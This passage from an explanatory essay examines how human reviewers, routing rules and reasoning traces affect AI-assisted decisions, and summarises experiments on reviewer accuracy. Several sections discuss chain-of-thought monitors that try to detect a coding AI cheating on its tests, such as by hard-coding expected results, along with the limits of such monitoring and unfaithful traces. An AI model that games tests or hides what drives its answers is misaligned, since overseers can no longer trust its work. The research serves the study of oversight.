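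The results probably differ from those of the Yale trial partly because the inventory players saw the outcome of each order before placing the next, so they could notice when the AI had gone wrong. The professionals at Yale handed in one piece of work and got no such feedback. The inventory players' advantage may also be temporary, since a better model might detect the missing shipment itself.

### Recalculating for each new model

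As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes of the 2024 meta-analysis, teams gained when the human was stronger and lost when the AI was, so a new model can reverse the answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much their own result would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o:

| Predicted result on 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
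| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, it makes little difference whether people or the AI decide every case. With Sol, having people decide every case raises the error rate by 3.4 percentage points. Dividing the cases between people and Sol still helps, but only by about 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o.

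At the running example's prices, the best division of cases between people and GPT-4o prevents 23 errors per 1,000 statements, worth 11,500, and requires 455 reviews costing 6,825. With Sol, the best division prevents about 4 errors, worth 2,000, and requires 139 reviews costing 2,085. People could still add value, but reviewing all 139 cases costs more than it saves because their lead over Sol is very small in most of them. The organisation would do better to send people only the cases where that lead exceeds three percentage points.

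These figures assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. They may also overstate what people can add, because statements that leave Sol unsure are probably harder for people too. On the other hand, when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

A routing rule can go wrong just as quickly. Suppose the organisation in the running example sends its 200 unusual cases to an unaided person, who is right in 70% of them, and then buys a new AI that is right in 75%. Keeping the rule would cause 10 more errors than letting the new AI decide, and would cost 8,000 more, including 3,000 for reviews. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough either, because Bansal, Nushi and colleagues show that a more accurate AI can make the team perform worse if it improves on cases the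 person would have solved anyway.

Much of the recalculation needs no new human work. The organisation can get a new baseline and a new benchmark by running the new model on old cases for which it already has outcomes and unaided human answers. It should first check that the model didn't see those cases in training. But it does need new data on how reviewers respond to the new AI's advice.

An organisation that automates its routine cases stops collecting human judgements on them, so it may not notice if the AI gets worse. Tan and colleagues recommend having humans fully review a random sample of cases. In the running example, checking 5% of the 800 routine cases would cost 600.

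### Reasons the payoff leaves out

Some reasons for keeping a reviewer have nothing to do with accuracy. Berger and colleagues point out that society can hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable, but not an algorithm. The law may also require human involvement, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-stakes uses. A third reason is contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision about them and have it reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. A count of right answers doesn't reflect any of these reasons, and it also misses rare disasters that a reviewer might prevent.

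An organisation can bring such reasons into the calculation as a constraint or as a price. A constraint suits a legal duty. The organisation drops every arrangement the law forbids and picks the best of the rest. In the fact-checking example, a rule that people must decide every case would lower accuracy with Sol by 3.7 percentage points. If the same rule applied in the running example, the organisation could not remove the reviewer or avoid the 15,000 for reviews. Retraining would then be worth 15,000 per 1,000 cases, because it prevents 30 of the present reviewer's errors.

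Pricing a benefit makes sense when the organisation can choose how much to pay for it. The present reviewer costs 23 per case more than the AI alone. Keeping them for accountability makes sense only if having a person answer for each decision is worth at least that much, and if no cheaper arrangement would do. Organisations that keep the reviewer for this reason are already paying 23 per case for accountability, though many will be reluctant to put a number on it.

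Cheaper arrangements often exist, because these reasons don't all require someone to review every case. Contestability requires a person who can hear appeals. If 5% of the people affected by routine decisions appealed, there would be 40 reviews per 1,000 cases, costing 600. But a reviewer who approves whatever the AI recommends provides only nominal accountability.

The value of keeping people skilled is harder to estimate. Berger and colleagues warn that people's abilities may decline when they routinely take an AI's advice. Automating all the routine cases could have a similar effect, since new staff usually learn on those before they handle unusual ones. A payoff calculated from this year's cases won't include the losses if nobody can judge the unusual ones in ten years.

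A selection rule can also leave out factors that matter to an organisation but rarely come up. In the peer-review data, fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never selected it for a person to judge. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which factors a person must always judge, whatever the rule selects. Adding ethics to the list meant one extra question per paper and left the accuracy of the predictions almost unchanged.

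## How the benchmark changes when the reviewer reads the AI's reasoning

Many AI systems now produce a reasoning trace, a text that sets out steps leading to their answer. An ideal agent who sees the answer usually gains nothing from also reading the trace, although real reviewers may decide better with it. A researcher who compares the benchmark with and without the trace will therefore often find that the trace has a value of zero, however good it is.

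### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

Guo and colleagues prove this in their paper on explanations. Suppose a program computes an explanation, such as a list of the features that mattered most, from a loan application's features and the AI's prediction. We can then compare an ideal agent that has only the features and the prediction with one that also has the explanation.

1. The agent with the explanation can't do worse than the other, because it can ignore the explanation.
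2. The agent without the explanation can run the program itself, get the same explanation and do whatever the other agent would do. So it can't do worse either.

The two agents must have the same expected payoff. If X stands for the features, A for the AI's prediction and Z for the explanation, then

R(X, A, Z) = R(X, A).

Bayes' rule gives the same result. All cases with the same features and prediction also have the same explanation, so seeing the explanation rules out none of them and leaves every probability unchanged.

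Statisticians call Z a garbling of X and A because someone could produce Z from X and A without any new information about the state. A clear and accurate summary is also a garbling, although the word suggests noise.

The second step of the proof is the easy half of a theorem by David Blackwell. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives the general argument: an agent with the better signal can always add noise to reproduce the poorer one, then apply whatever rule it would have used with that. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the harder half, which is that if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, then adding randomness to the better signal can generate the poorer one. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed an earlier restriction to signals with finitely many possible values.

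A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so an agent that ran the model itself might get a different trace from the one the reviewer saw. But both traces would come from the same process, which has no access to the true answer, so on average they would lead to the same payoff.

The AI's prediction is redundant for the same reason if the agent has everything the AI used, since the agent could then run the AI itself. In the running example, the AI's answer was worth 0.10 to the ideal agent because the agent had only the unaided human's "yes" or "no" and not the application. The AI's answer summarised details the agent couldn't see.

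General knowledge in a reasoning trace doesn't help the ideal agent, because the agent already knows how signals and states are related. A real reviewer may still learn something from a trace that includes, for example, the fact that people with seasonal jobs often repay in full after a few late payments. Reasoning therefore adds value by helping real reviewers extract what they would otherwise miss from information they already have.

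### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues propose three measures to replace the comparison that always gives zero. In the running example, the signals are the case type and both first answers. "Yes" is right in half the cases, and the reviewer is equally reliable when saying "yes" and "no".

| Value | Calculation | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal agent with all the signals, minus the no-information baseline | 0.840 − 0.500 = 0.340 |
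| Human-complementary | Ideal agent with all the signals, minus an ideal agent that has only people's decisions without the explanation | 0.840 − 0.784 = 0.056 |
| Behavioural | People with the explanation, minus people without it | Depends on the explanation |

The theoretical value depends only on the decision and the signals, so it is the same for every explanation and a researcher can check it before designing one. The human-complementary value uses complementary information value to measure the value of the information people leave unused. Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the explanation.

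The paper's medical example is the biopsy decision described earlier, with a payoff of 0.5 for doing no biopsy. The X-rays and other patient information are worth 0.12 to an ideal agent, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so an explanation could help.

The researchers also calculated how much four kinds of explanation were worth on their own, to an agent that couldn't see the patient information. Two were feature scores, from SHAP and a similar method called LIME. The other two each showed a similar patient, one for whom the model made the same prediction and one for whom it made the opposite prediction. The similar-patient explanations were worth more than the feature scores, but all four were worth much less than 0.12, so a doctor who read the explanation instead of the X-ray would lose most of the available value.

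An explanation can have behavioural value even if it contains no information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people overrode the AI too often. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13) compared with showing its prediction alone. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The random words can't have helped anyone tell good predictions from bad ones. Most likely, any highlighting made the AI's answer look better supported, so people accepted it more often.

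### A helpful trace and a persuasive one

Suppose the reviewer in the running example can't recognise unusual cases. The irregular income is in the file, but the reviewer doesn't notice it. All disagreements look alike to this reviewer, who therefore does best by following the AI every time, which gets 800 cases right.

Now suppose the AI's trace mentions the irregular income in every unusual case. A reviewer who knows the AI does badly on such applications can trust their own judgement there and get up to 840 right. The ideal agent gets 840 with or without the trace, because it could already see the case type.

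A different trace might be fluent and confident in every case but contain no information about the case type. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation as a result, the team's score rises from 784 to 800.

| Right out of 1,000 | No trace | Trace that shows the case type | Persuasive trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| Best possible for a reviewer who can't recognise unusual cases | 800 | 840 | 800 |
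| Actual reviewer | 784 | 814 | 800 |

The figure of 814 is based on the assumption that the helpful trace changes the reviewer's choices as much as learning where the AI was weak changed them in the earlier example. The behavioural value is then 0.030 for the helpful trace and 0.016 for the persuasive one. A study that reported only those two numbers would make the persuasive trace look about half as good as the helpful one. The persuasive trace does improve the team's performance, but only by making the reviewer agree with everything. The reviewer then adds nothing, and the organisation could get the same 800 without paying for reviews.

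The persuasive trace also stops helping if the AI is no longer more accurate than the reviewer. In the earlier example where 600 of the 1,000 cases were unusual, the AI alone got 650 right and the reviewer got 672. Persuading that reviewer to agree with the AI every time would mean 22 fewer right answers.

A researcher can tell the two traces apart by checking how often the reviewer follows the AI in each kind of disagreement. With the helpful trace, the rate rises from 80% to 90% in routine cases and falls from 70% to 30% in unusual ones. With the persuasive trace, both rates rise to 100%.

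The helpful trace is also relevant to a dispute about what makes an explanation useful. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because an explanation can also prompt people to use their own knowledge. If the trace mentions irregular income, an informed reviewer can tell whose judgement to trust, even though the mention doesn't let them verify the AI's answer about the loan.

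### When a trace contains new information

The redundancy result holds only if the ideal agent has all the information that went into the trace. A reviewer often sees less than the AI did, for example a one-page summary of a long medical record. If the reviewer in the running example saw the two answers but not the file, a trace that gave the case type would raise the ideal agent's score from 0.80 to 0.84. The same trace can therefore be worth 0.04 or nothing, depending on which other signals the researcher gives the ideal agent.

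Traces can also contain documents the AI retrieved or results from tools it used. *Position* (2026), which argues for using Bayesian decision theory to control AI agents, treats such material as observations that bear on an unknown state. It acknowledges that it is hard to work out how a long text changes the probabilities.

Suppose the AI looks up tax records that settle 40 of the 100 unusual disagreements. The ideal agent gets all 40 of those right, along with 70% of the other 60, for a total of 82 instead of 70. The benchmark rises from 0.840 to 0.852. An ideal agent that had the records without the AI's commentary would do just as well, so the researcher should add the records to the list of signals and treat the commentary as a garbling. Giving the reviewer the records themselves also makes sense, since the AI's description of them may be incomplete or wrong.

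If the AI uses a tool to run a calculation on figures already in the file, the result isn't new information, because the ideal agent could have done the same calculation. A new laboratory test or a query to an outside database does add information. So does a model's memory of the particular case, if its training data included a news report about the defendant.

A reasoning trace can help even an ideal agent if the question is about what the AI did. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a monitor that reads the prompt and the trace but not the output. It has to predict whether the output has some property, such as containing code that cheats on its tests. The monitor can't tell from the prompt alone, because the AI may cheat on one run and not on another.

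Reading the trace provably raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by between zero and √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the trace and the property given the prompt, a measure of how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property. If I is 0.02 (measured with natural logarithms), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A trace that closely matches the output may still not help the monitor, because the match may have nothing to do with cheating. The trace would also add nothing for an ideal monitor that could see the output, if the output settled the question.

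### When the question already fixes the answer

In mathematics, the ideal agent doesn't need an AI or a reviewer. Whether a number is prime follows from the number, and whether a program meets its specification follows from the program and the specification, so an agent that draws every conclusion from its information gets every answer right. The full-information benchmark is therefore 100% even without a reasoning trace. That figure is correct, but it can't be used to judge whether a reviewer who catches 70% of errors is doing well, or whether a clearer proof would help.

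*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes this as a paradox in information theory. Classical theory implies that processing data by fixed rules can't meaningfully increase the information in it. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the program AlphaZero learned to play games at a superhuman level from little more than their rules. The paradox disappears once the theory allows for observers with limited computing power.

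*Information, Processes and Games* (2016) makes the related point that whether a calculation adds information depends on who is using it and what for. For example, multiplying 3 by 5 gives new information to someone who wants the product, while someone who has 15 and wants its factors gains information by factoring it.

The ideal score may also be unattainable in decisions that don't look mathematical. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers people who know exactly how a signal arises but have no table showing how likely it is in each state. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's records, reporting choices and audit produce its published accounts, but still has to work out what a particular set of accounts implies.

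Liu proves that unless one action is best in every state, no efficient method can find the best action after every possible signal. Even with approximation, no efficient method can guarantee a better result than a person could get by ignoring the signal, even if only two signals are possible. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. The proofs rely on standard unproven assumptions in computer science, such as P ≠ NP.

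These worst-case results show that some signals are too hard to interpret, but they don't show that loan files or X-rays are among them. Liu also shows that a good average score is achievable, with high probability, if there aren't too many different signals. This is done by simulating many signals in each state and choosing, for each signal, the action that would have done best. The number of simulations has to grow in proportion to the number of different signals, so the method isn't practical for free text, where almost every signal is unique.

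A reviewer who falls short of the ideal score may still have done as well as anyone could in the time available, so the shortfall alone isn't evidence of poor judgement.

### Benchmarks for reviewers with limits

One fix is to keep the decision problem but limit the agent. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this by restricting the agent to a chosen set of prediction rules. The paper gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In classical information theory, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded messages, because an agent with unlimited computing power could break the code. For a reader without that power, only the decoded messages are useful.

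Their measure of usable information is how much better the best permitted rule predicts with the signal than without it. They score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, but the same idea works with any payoff:

bounded benchmark = the highest expected payoff of any rule on the permitted list.

For the reviewer who can't recognise unusual cases, the best permitted rule is to always follow the AI, which gives 0.80. The trace that shows the case type lets this reviewer follow the AI in routine cases and their own judgement in unusual ones, which raises the benchmark by 0.04, to 0.84. The persuasive trace adds no useful rule, so the benchmark stays at 0.80.

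Xu, Zhao and colleagues require the list to include the option of ignoring the signal, so no signal can have a negative value. Real reviewers may be unable to ignore a confident argument once they have read it, so a trace with a positive bounded value can still make their decisions worse. A bounded benchmark is therefore still an upper limit and doesn't predict how people will behave.

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of people who fall short of the ideal, each of whom would need a different kind of help from an explanation. One kind, the misinformed person, sees only a blurred version of the features, like the reviewer who misses the irregular income. An explanation helps them if it makes the missing detail easier to see. Another, the misoptimising person, judges the probabilities correctly but often picks the wrong action, perhaps because they are short of time. An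 explanation can help them judge when the AI is likely to be right, so that they can rely on its answer in those cases.

An uninformed person doesn't know how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the state. Telling this person that an applicant has an irregular income wouldn't help, because they don't know that the AI does badly on such cases. They need to be told the probability, for example that the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements like this one.

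Another way to model a limited reviewer is to put a price on mental effort. In a standard model that *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes, people start from a default habit and weigh the benefit of departing from it against the cost. For a reviewer choosing between two answers, the model gives

odds of following the AI = habitual odds × e^(β × advantage),

where the advantage is the AI's chance of being right minus the reviewer's, and β is how strongly the reviewer responds to it. A low β means that departing from habit is costly.

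In the running example, the advantage of following the AI is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 in routine disagreements and 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 in unusual ones. The reviewer follows the AI in 80% of routine disagreements and 70% of unusual ones. The model matches both rates if the reviewer habitually follows the AI 74% of the time and β is 0.49, which is very low. If a clear trace made it ten times easier to depart from habit (β = 4.9), the reviewer would follow the AI in 99% of routine disagreements and 29% of unusual ones, and would get about 827 cases right.

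Two adjustable numbers can fit almost any pair of rates, so the match isn't evidence that the reviewer thinks this way. All bounded benchmarks have this weakness, because researchers who choose the limits after seeing the results can make nearly any behaviour look like the best possible. They should set the limits in advance, using separate evidence. They could run a pilot to test which features reviewers can recognise, or have experienced reviewers judge a sample of cases with plenty of time.

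Anwar and colleagues show that two errors together set an upper limit on how far a real monitor can fall short of an ideal one. The "information gap" is the monitor's failure to understand what the trace implies about the AI's output. The "elicitation error" is its failure to recognise the property it is checking for, even if it knew the output. For example, a person checking a coding AI may misread its plan, or may understand the plan but not realise that writing the expected test results into the program is cheating. Practice on traces paired with their outputs should reduce the information gap, while a clearer definition of cheating should reduce the elicitation error.

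### Sound reasoning or right answers

A reviewer who reads the AI's reasoning can also judge whether the argument is sound. The decision problem then has a different state, which changes the value of the reasoning trace.

A correct answer is not reliable evidence of sound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three small language models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. These percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models are far weaker than today's best and the results depend on where the paper set its cut-off for "flawed".

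Even perfect knowledge of which answers are right may not help someone judge whether the AI's arguments are sound. Suppose that in the running example, all 200 of the AI's wrong answers and half of its 800 right ones rest on flawed reasoning, so only 400 of the 1,000 arguments are sound. Someone who called every argument unsound would be right 600 times. Someone who knew which answers were right, and called the argument sound in exactly those cases, would also be right 600 times, about 400 sound arguments and 200 unsound ones.

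The reviewer is now judging the trace itself, so the redundancy result no longer applies to it, because the case features don't reveal which argument the AI wrote. An ideal agent that reads the argument can tell whether it is sound, so its score rises from 0.60 to 1.00. But that perfect score is as uninformative as the one in mathematics, so the researcher again needs a bounded benchmark.

Which state to use depends on what the organisation will do with the work. A lender deciding on a single loan loses money by rejecting a right answer, even if the argument for it is bad. Soundness matters more when people will reuse the reasoning, as with a proof that others build on or a method used in hundreds of later decisions. Under uncertainty, a sound argument can also lead to a wrong answer, as in the umbrella example.

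Soundness is also harder to establish than correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to label a model's analyses of possible security flaws in code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Two human judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A jury of three language models, given the code, the trace and the reference answer, matched the human labels on 42% of one model's analyses. Always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. If experts disagree about the state, researchers should have several of them label each argument and report how much the benchmark depends on whose labels they use.

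A reviewer who reads the AI's reasoning may be able to send the work back instead of accepting an answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, and a second attempt is right 90% of the time but carries a 0.10-point deduction, for an expected payoff of 0.80. The ideal agent would accept the AI's answer in routine disagreements, where it is right 85% of the time, and shared answers, which are right 86% of the time. It would send back the 100 unusual disagreements, where the better answer is right only 70% of the time, and this would raise the benchmark from 0.84 to 0.85.

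Reviewers may also have to name the faulty step. Suppose half of all traces contain one faulty step out of ten. A reviewer who tosses a coin to decide whether each trace is sound will be right half the time, but if they then pick the faulty step at random, they will identify it in only 5% of flawed traces. Naming the correct step is therefore much better evidence that the reviewer understood the argument. A reviewer who calls every trace sound would still be right half the time, so researchers should report the results for flawed traces separately.

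### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the timing aspect of faithfulness in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they used the model's internal activity to estimate whether it had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had reached that answer yet.

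The internal signal and the written reasoning matched on only 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the written reasoning continued. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, which suggests that much of that text played no part in producing them.

This measure tracks only when the answer appears, not whether the steps are true. A model that checks its work before stating a conclusion would also produce mismatches. The results varied a lot between tasks, from 4% agreement for one model on a planning test to over 90% for other models on logic and knowledge questions.

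An unfaithful trace can still be useful. A valid proof supports its conclusion even if the model wrote it after finding the answer some other way. If the state is whether the answer is right or the argument is sound, the trace's value depends on how well it helps the reviewer judge that. Li, Ma and colleagues similarly warn against treating evidence that a trace is faithful as evidence that a monitor can use it, or the reverse. In one of their tests, a monitor correctly identified in all 22 cases whether a misleading hint had changed the AI's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result didn't show that the trace had helped.

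The faithfulness of the AI's reasoning traces matters when the state the reviewer has to judge is what the AI relied on. Suppose a lender forbids the use of postcodes, but they influence 200 of the AI's 1,000 decisions, and only 50 of those 200 traces mention it. Postcodes then influenced 150 of the 950 decisions whose traces don't mention them, or about 16%. Reading such a trace should therefore lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the postcode influenced the decision only from 20% to 16%, but a reviewer who assumes the trace is complete will lower it to zero. A more direct test is to rerun the AI several times with only the postcode changed.

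## What studies of reviewing reasoning have found

In recent experiments, people who saw an AI's answer with its reasoning usually agreed with the AI more often than people who saw the answer alone, but clear gains in accuracy were rare.

### The answer with and without reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could follow but rarely solve. They asked 125 high-school graduates to each judge an AI's answers to eight problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Half the answers were right, and each correct judgement earned a $0.25 bonus. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation: the AI's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and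 against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | Accuracy if the AI were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 63% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 68% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 65% |

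Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for the full trace, because people who read it accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers. But with about 200 judgements per group, a lead of 6.6 points has a margin of error of around 10 points, so it isn't certain that any of the explanations helped.

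The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so calling every answer right would have scored 50%. The last column applies the same acceptance rates to an AI that is right 80% of the time. The full trace then beats the two-sided explanation, but calling every answer right beats both. The best display can therefore depend on how often the AI is right, though the column isn't a forecast, because people would probably accept more answers from a better AI.

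Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces, although only the traces came from the model's work on the problem. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems) from its utility (whether it helps people reach their goal). A rating may reflect plausibility rather than utility.

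*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the situation in which a reviewer should be most valuable, when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. The study's 752 participants played hiring managers. A formula based on ratings for education, experience and personality fit determined which candidates were right to hire, and the AI never saw the personality rating. Participants didn't see it either for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20 they did, and the researchers told them that the AI did not.

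Each participant made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their decision. Both the initial and final decisions earned money if correct. The recommendation came with no reasoning, one line of reasoning, or three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
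| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people had the rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes people rely less on what they know. The last row probably overstates the harm, because reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. Part of the smaller rise therefore comes from a higher starting point. The second row is better evidence because it shows people agreeing more with an AI they knew lacked the most important rating.

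The study recorded first decisions and had an answer-only group, so its data can be used to measure the behavioural value of the reasoning. Because a known formula produced the outcomes, one could also calculate the ideal agent's score, which would show how much of the personality rating's value each group left unused.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Each person judged 20 cases with predictions from GPT-4o. Some saw the prediction alone, and others saw it with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

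Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the displays. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations raised agreement less than neutral ones did, but people took longer to answer after reading them. The timer started only when the whole explanation was on screen, so the recorded times exclude much of the reading time.

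Between 22.5% and 31% of participants in each group scored higher than the AI on their own 20 cases. This isn't evidence of skill, because someone who copies an AI that is right 70% of the time, but overrides it in one randomly chosen case, has a 30% chance of beating it. The study also didn't record participants' judgements before they saw the AI's answers, so some of their agreement with the AI may have been coincidence.

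*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of an explanation by showing them one after the other. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then saw the answer of an AI with a stated accuracy of 76%, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose after the answer and levelled off after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. The explanation may have had less influence than if it had appeared with the answer, because participants had already answered twice by then.

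### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for explanations that led people to the right decision. Developers usually train models to give explanations that please readers or help the model get the right answer.

The task was to tell whether a short social-media post was written by a person or an AI. Half the posts were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. Each post came with hints about what to look for, such as typos or neatly balanced phrases, but not the AI's verdict. In the first stage, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from three leading models and were right 51.3% of the time.

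The researchers used those decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people respond to a given post and set of hints. They then trained another model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer. In a randomised experiment with 693 people, accuracy was 63.7% with these hints (95% interval 60.4% to 66.8%) and between 51.0% and 55.1% with hints from three other training methods. Those three methods are the right comparison, because the 51.3% came from an earlier stage with different posts and models.

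No group saw the posts without hints, so the study can't show whether ordinary hints helped, hurt or did nothing. But readers can work out the AI-alone score from the paper. One of the comparison models was trained to give a verdict along with its hints, and its verdict was right on 85.7% of test posts. If those posts were as hard as the ones people judged, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an ideal agent that reads the posts can score at least that high.

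| | Accuracy | Share of the distance from 50% to 85.7% |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary hints, first stage | 51.3% | 4% |
| People with hints trained on human decisions | 63.7% | 38% |
| Model alone | 85.7% | 100% |

The shares are upper limits, because an ideal agent might do better than this model. Even with the best hints, people were 22 points less accurate than the model alone. An organisation that only wanted posts sorted correctly would do better to use the model's verdict.

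People also missed much of the information they had. Qwen 3.6, without any special training, judged posts correctly 76.4% of the time when given the same kind of hints as the first-stage volunteers.

The trained hints may have worked partly by revealing the model's verdict. A hint about polished phrasing suggests an AI author, and one about typos suggests a person. In the first stage, people correctly identified 65% of AI-written posts when the hints pointed to AI-like features but only 37% when they pointed to human-like ones. Adding a group that saw only the model's verdict would show whether people learned anything from the hints or just got the model's answer in a less reliable form.

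### Evidence or explanation

A reviewer can also check the material behind an AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group saw the verdict and the AI's stated certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

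Participants said they had based their decision on the documents in 68% of cases and on the explanation in 52%. About two thirds opened both documents for every claim. These figures don't measure how much the documents or the explanation improved their decisions.

In the paper, people accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If asking for more research is the right response to a wrong verdict, these rates imply that they chose well 69% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who accepted every verdict. The three groups scored between 68% and 70%, so the explanations made no visible difference to decision quality.

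The explanations saved people some reading. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. But every group had access to the documents, so the study couldn't measure how much the documents helped.

The design also steered people towards the AI. In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true, and people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers then asked people instead whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit.

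*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared a source document alone with the same document plus either an AI explanation or passages retrieved from the document. The explanation made people rely on the AI more, which led them to miss errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. When the answer combined several pieces of information, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the document alone.

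### Reading an agent's action log

An AI agent that carries out a task on the web leaves a log of its steps that can be much longer than an explanation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check such logs. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one task in the first study, participants worked with the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

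The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished log. About two thirds of the outputs were wrong, so calling every output wrong would have scored about 66%.

| Summary | Errors caught | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

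Only the checklist beat that simple rule. People who missed errors often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression when it leaves out how well the agent carried out each step. The three summaries were paired with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap.

The third study combined the checklist with the full log and compared this new interface with the ordinary log. Each of 12 new participants judged four outputs with each interface, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, or 37 and 35 right judgements out of 48. The published averages also reveal how the judgements divide, assuming that all 48 for each interface counted:

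| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. With the new interface, they seem to have caught errors faster, but they were also more confident when they missed one. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

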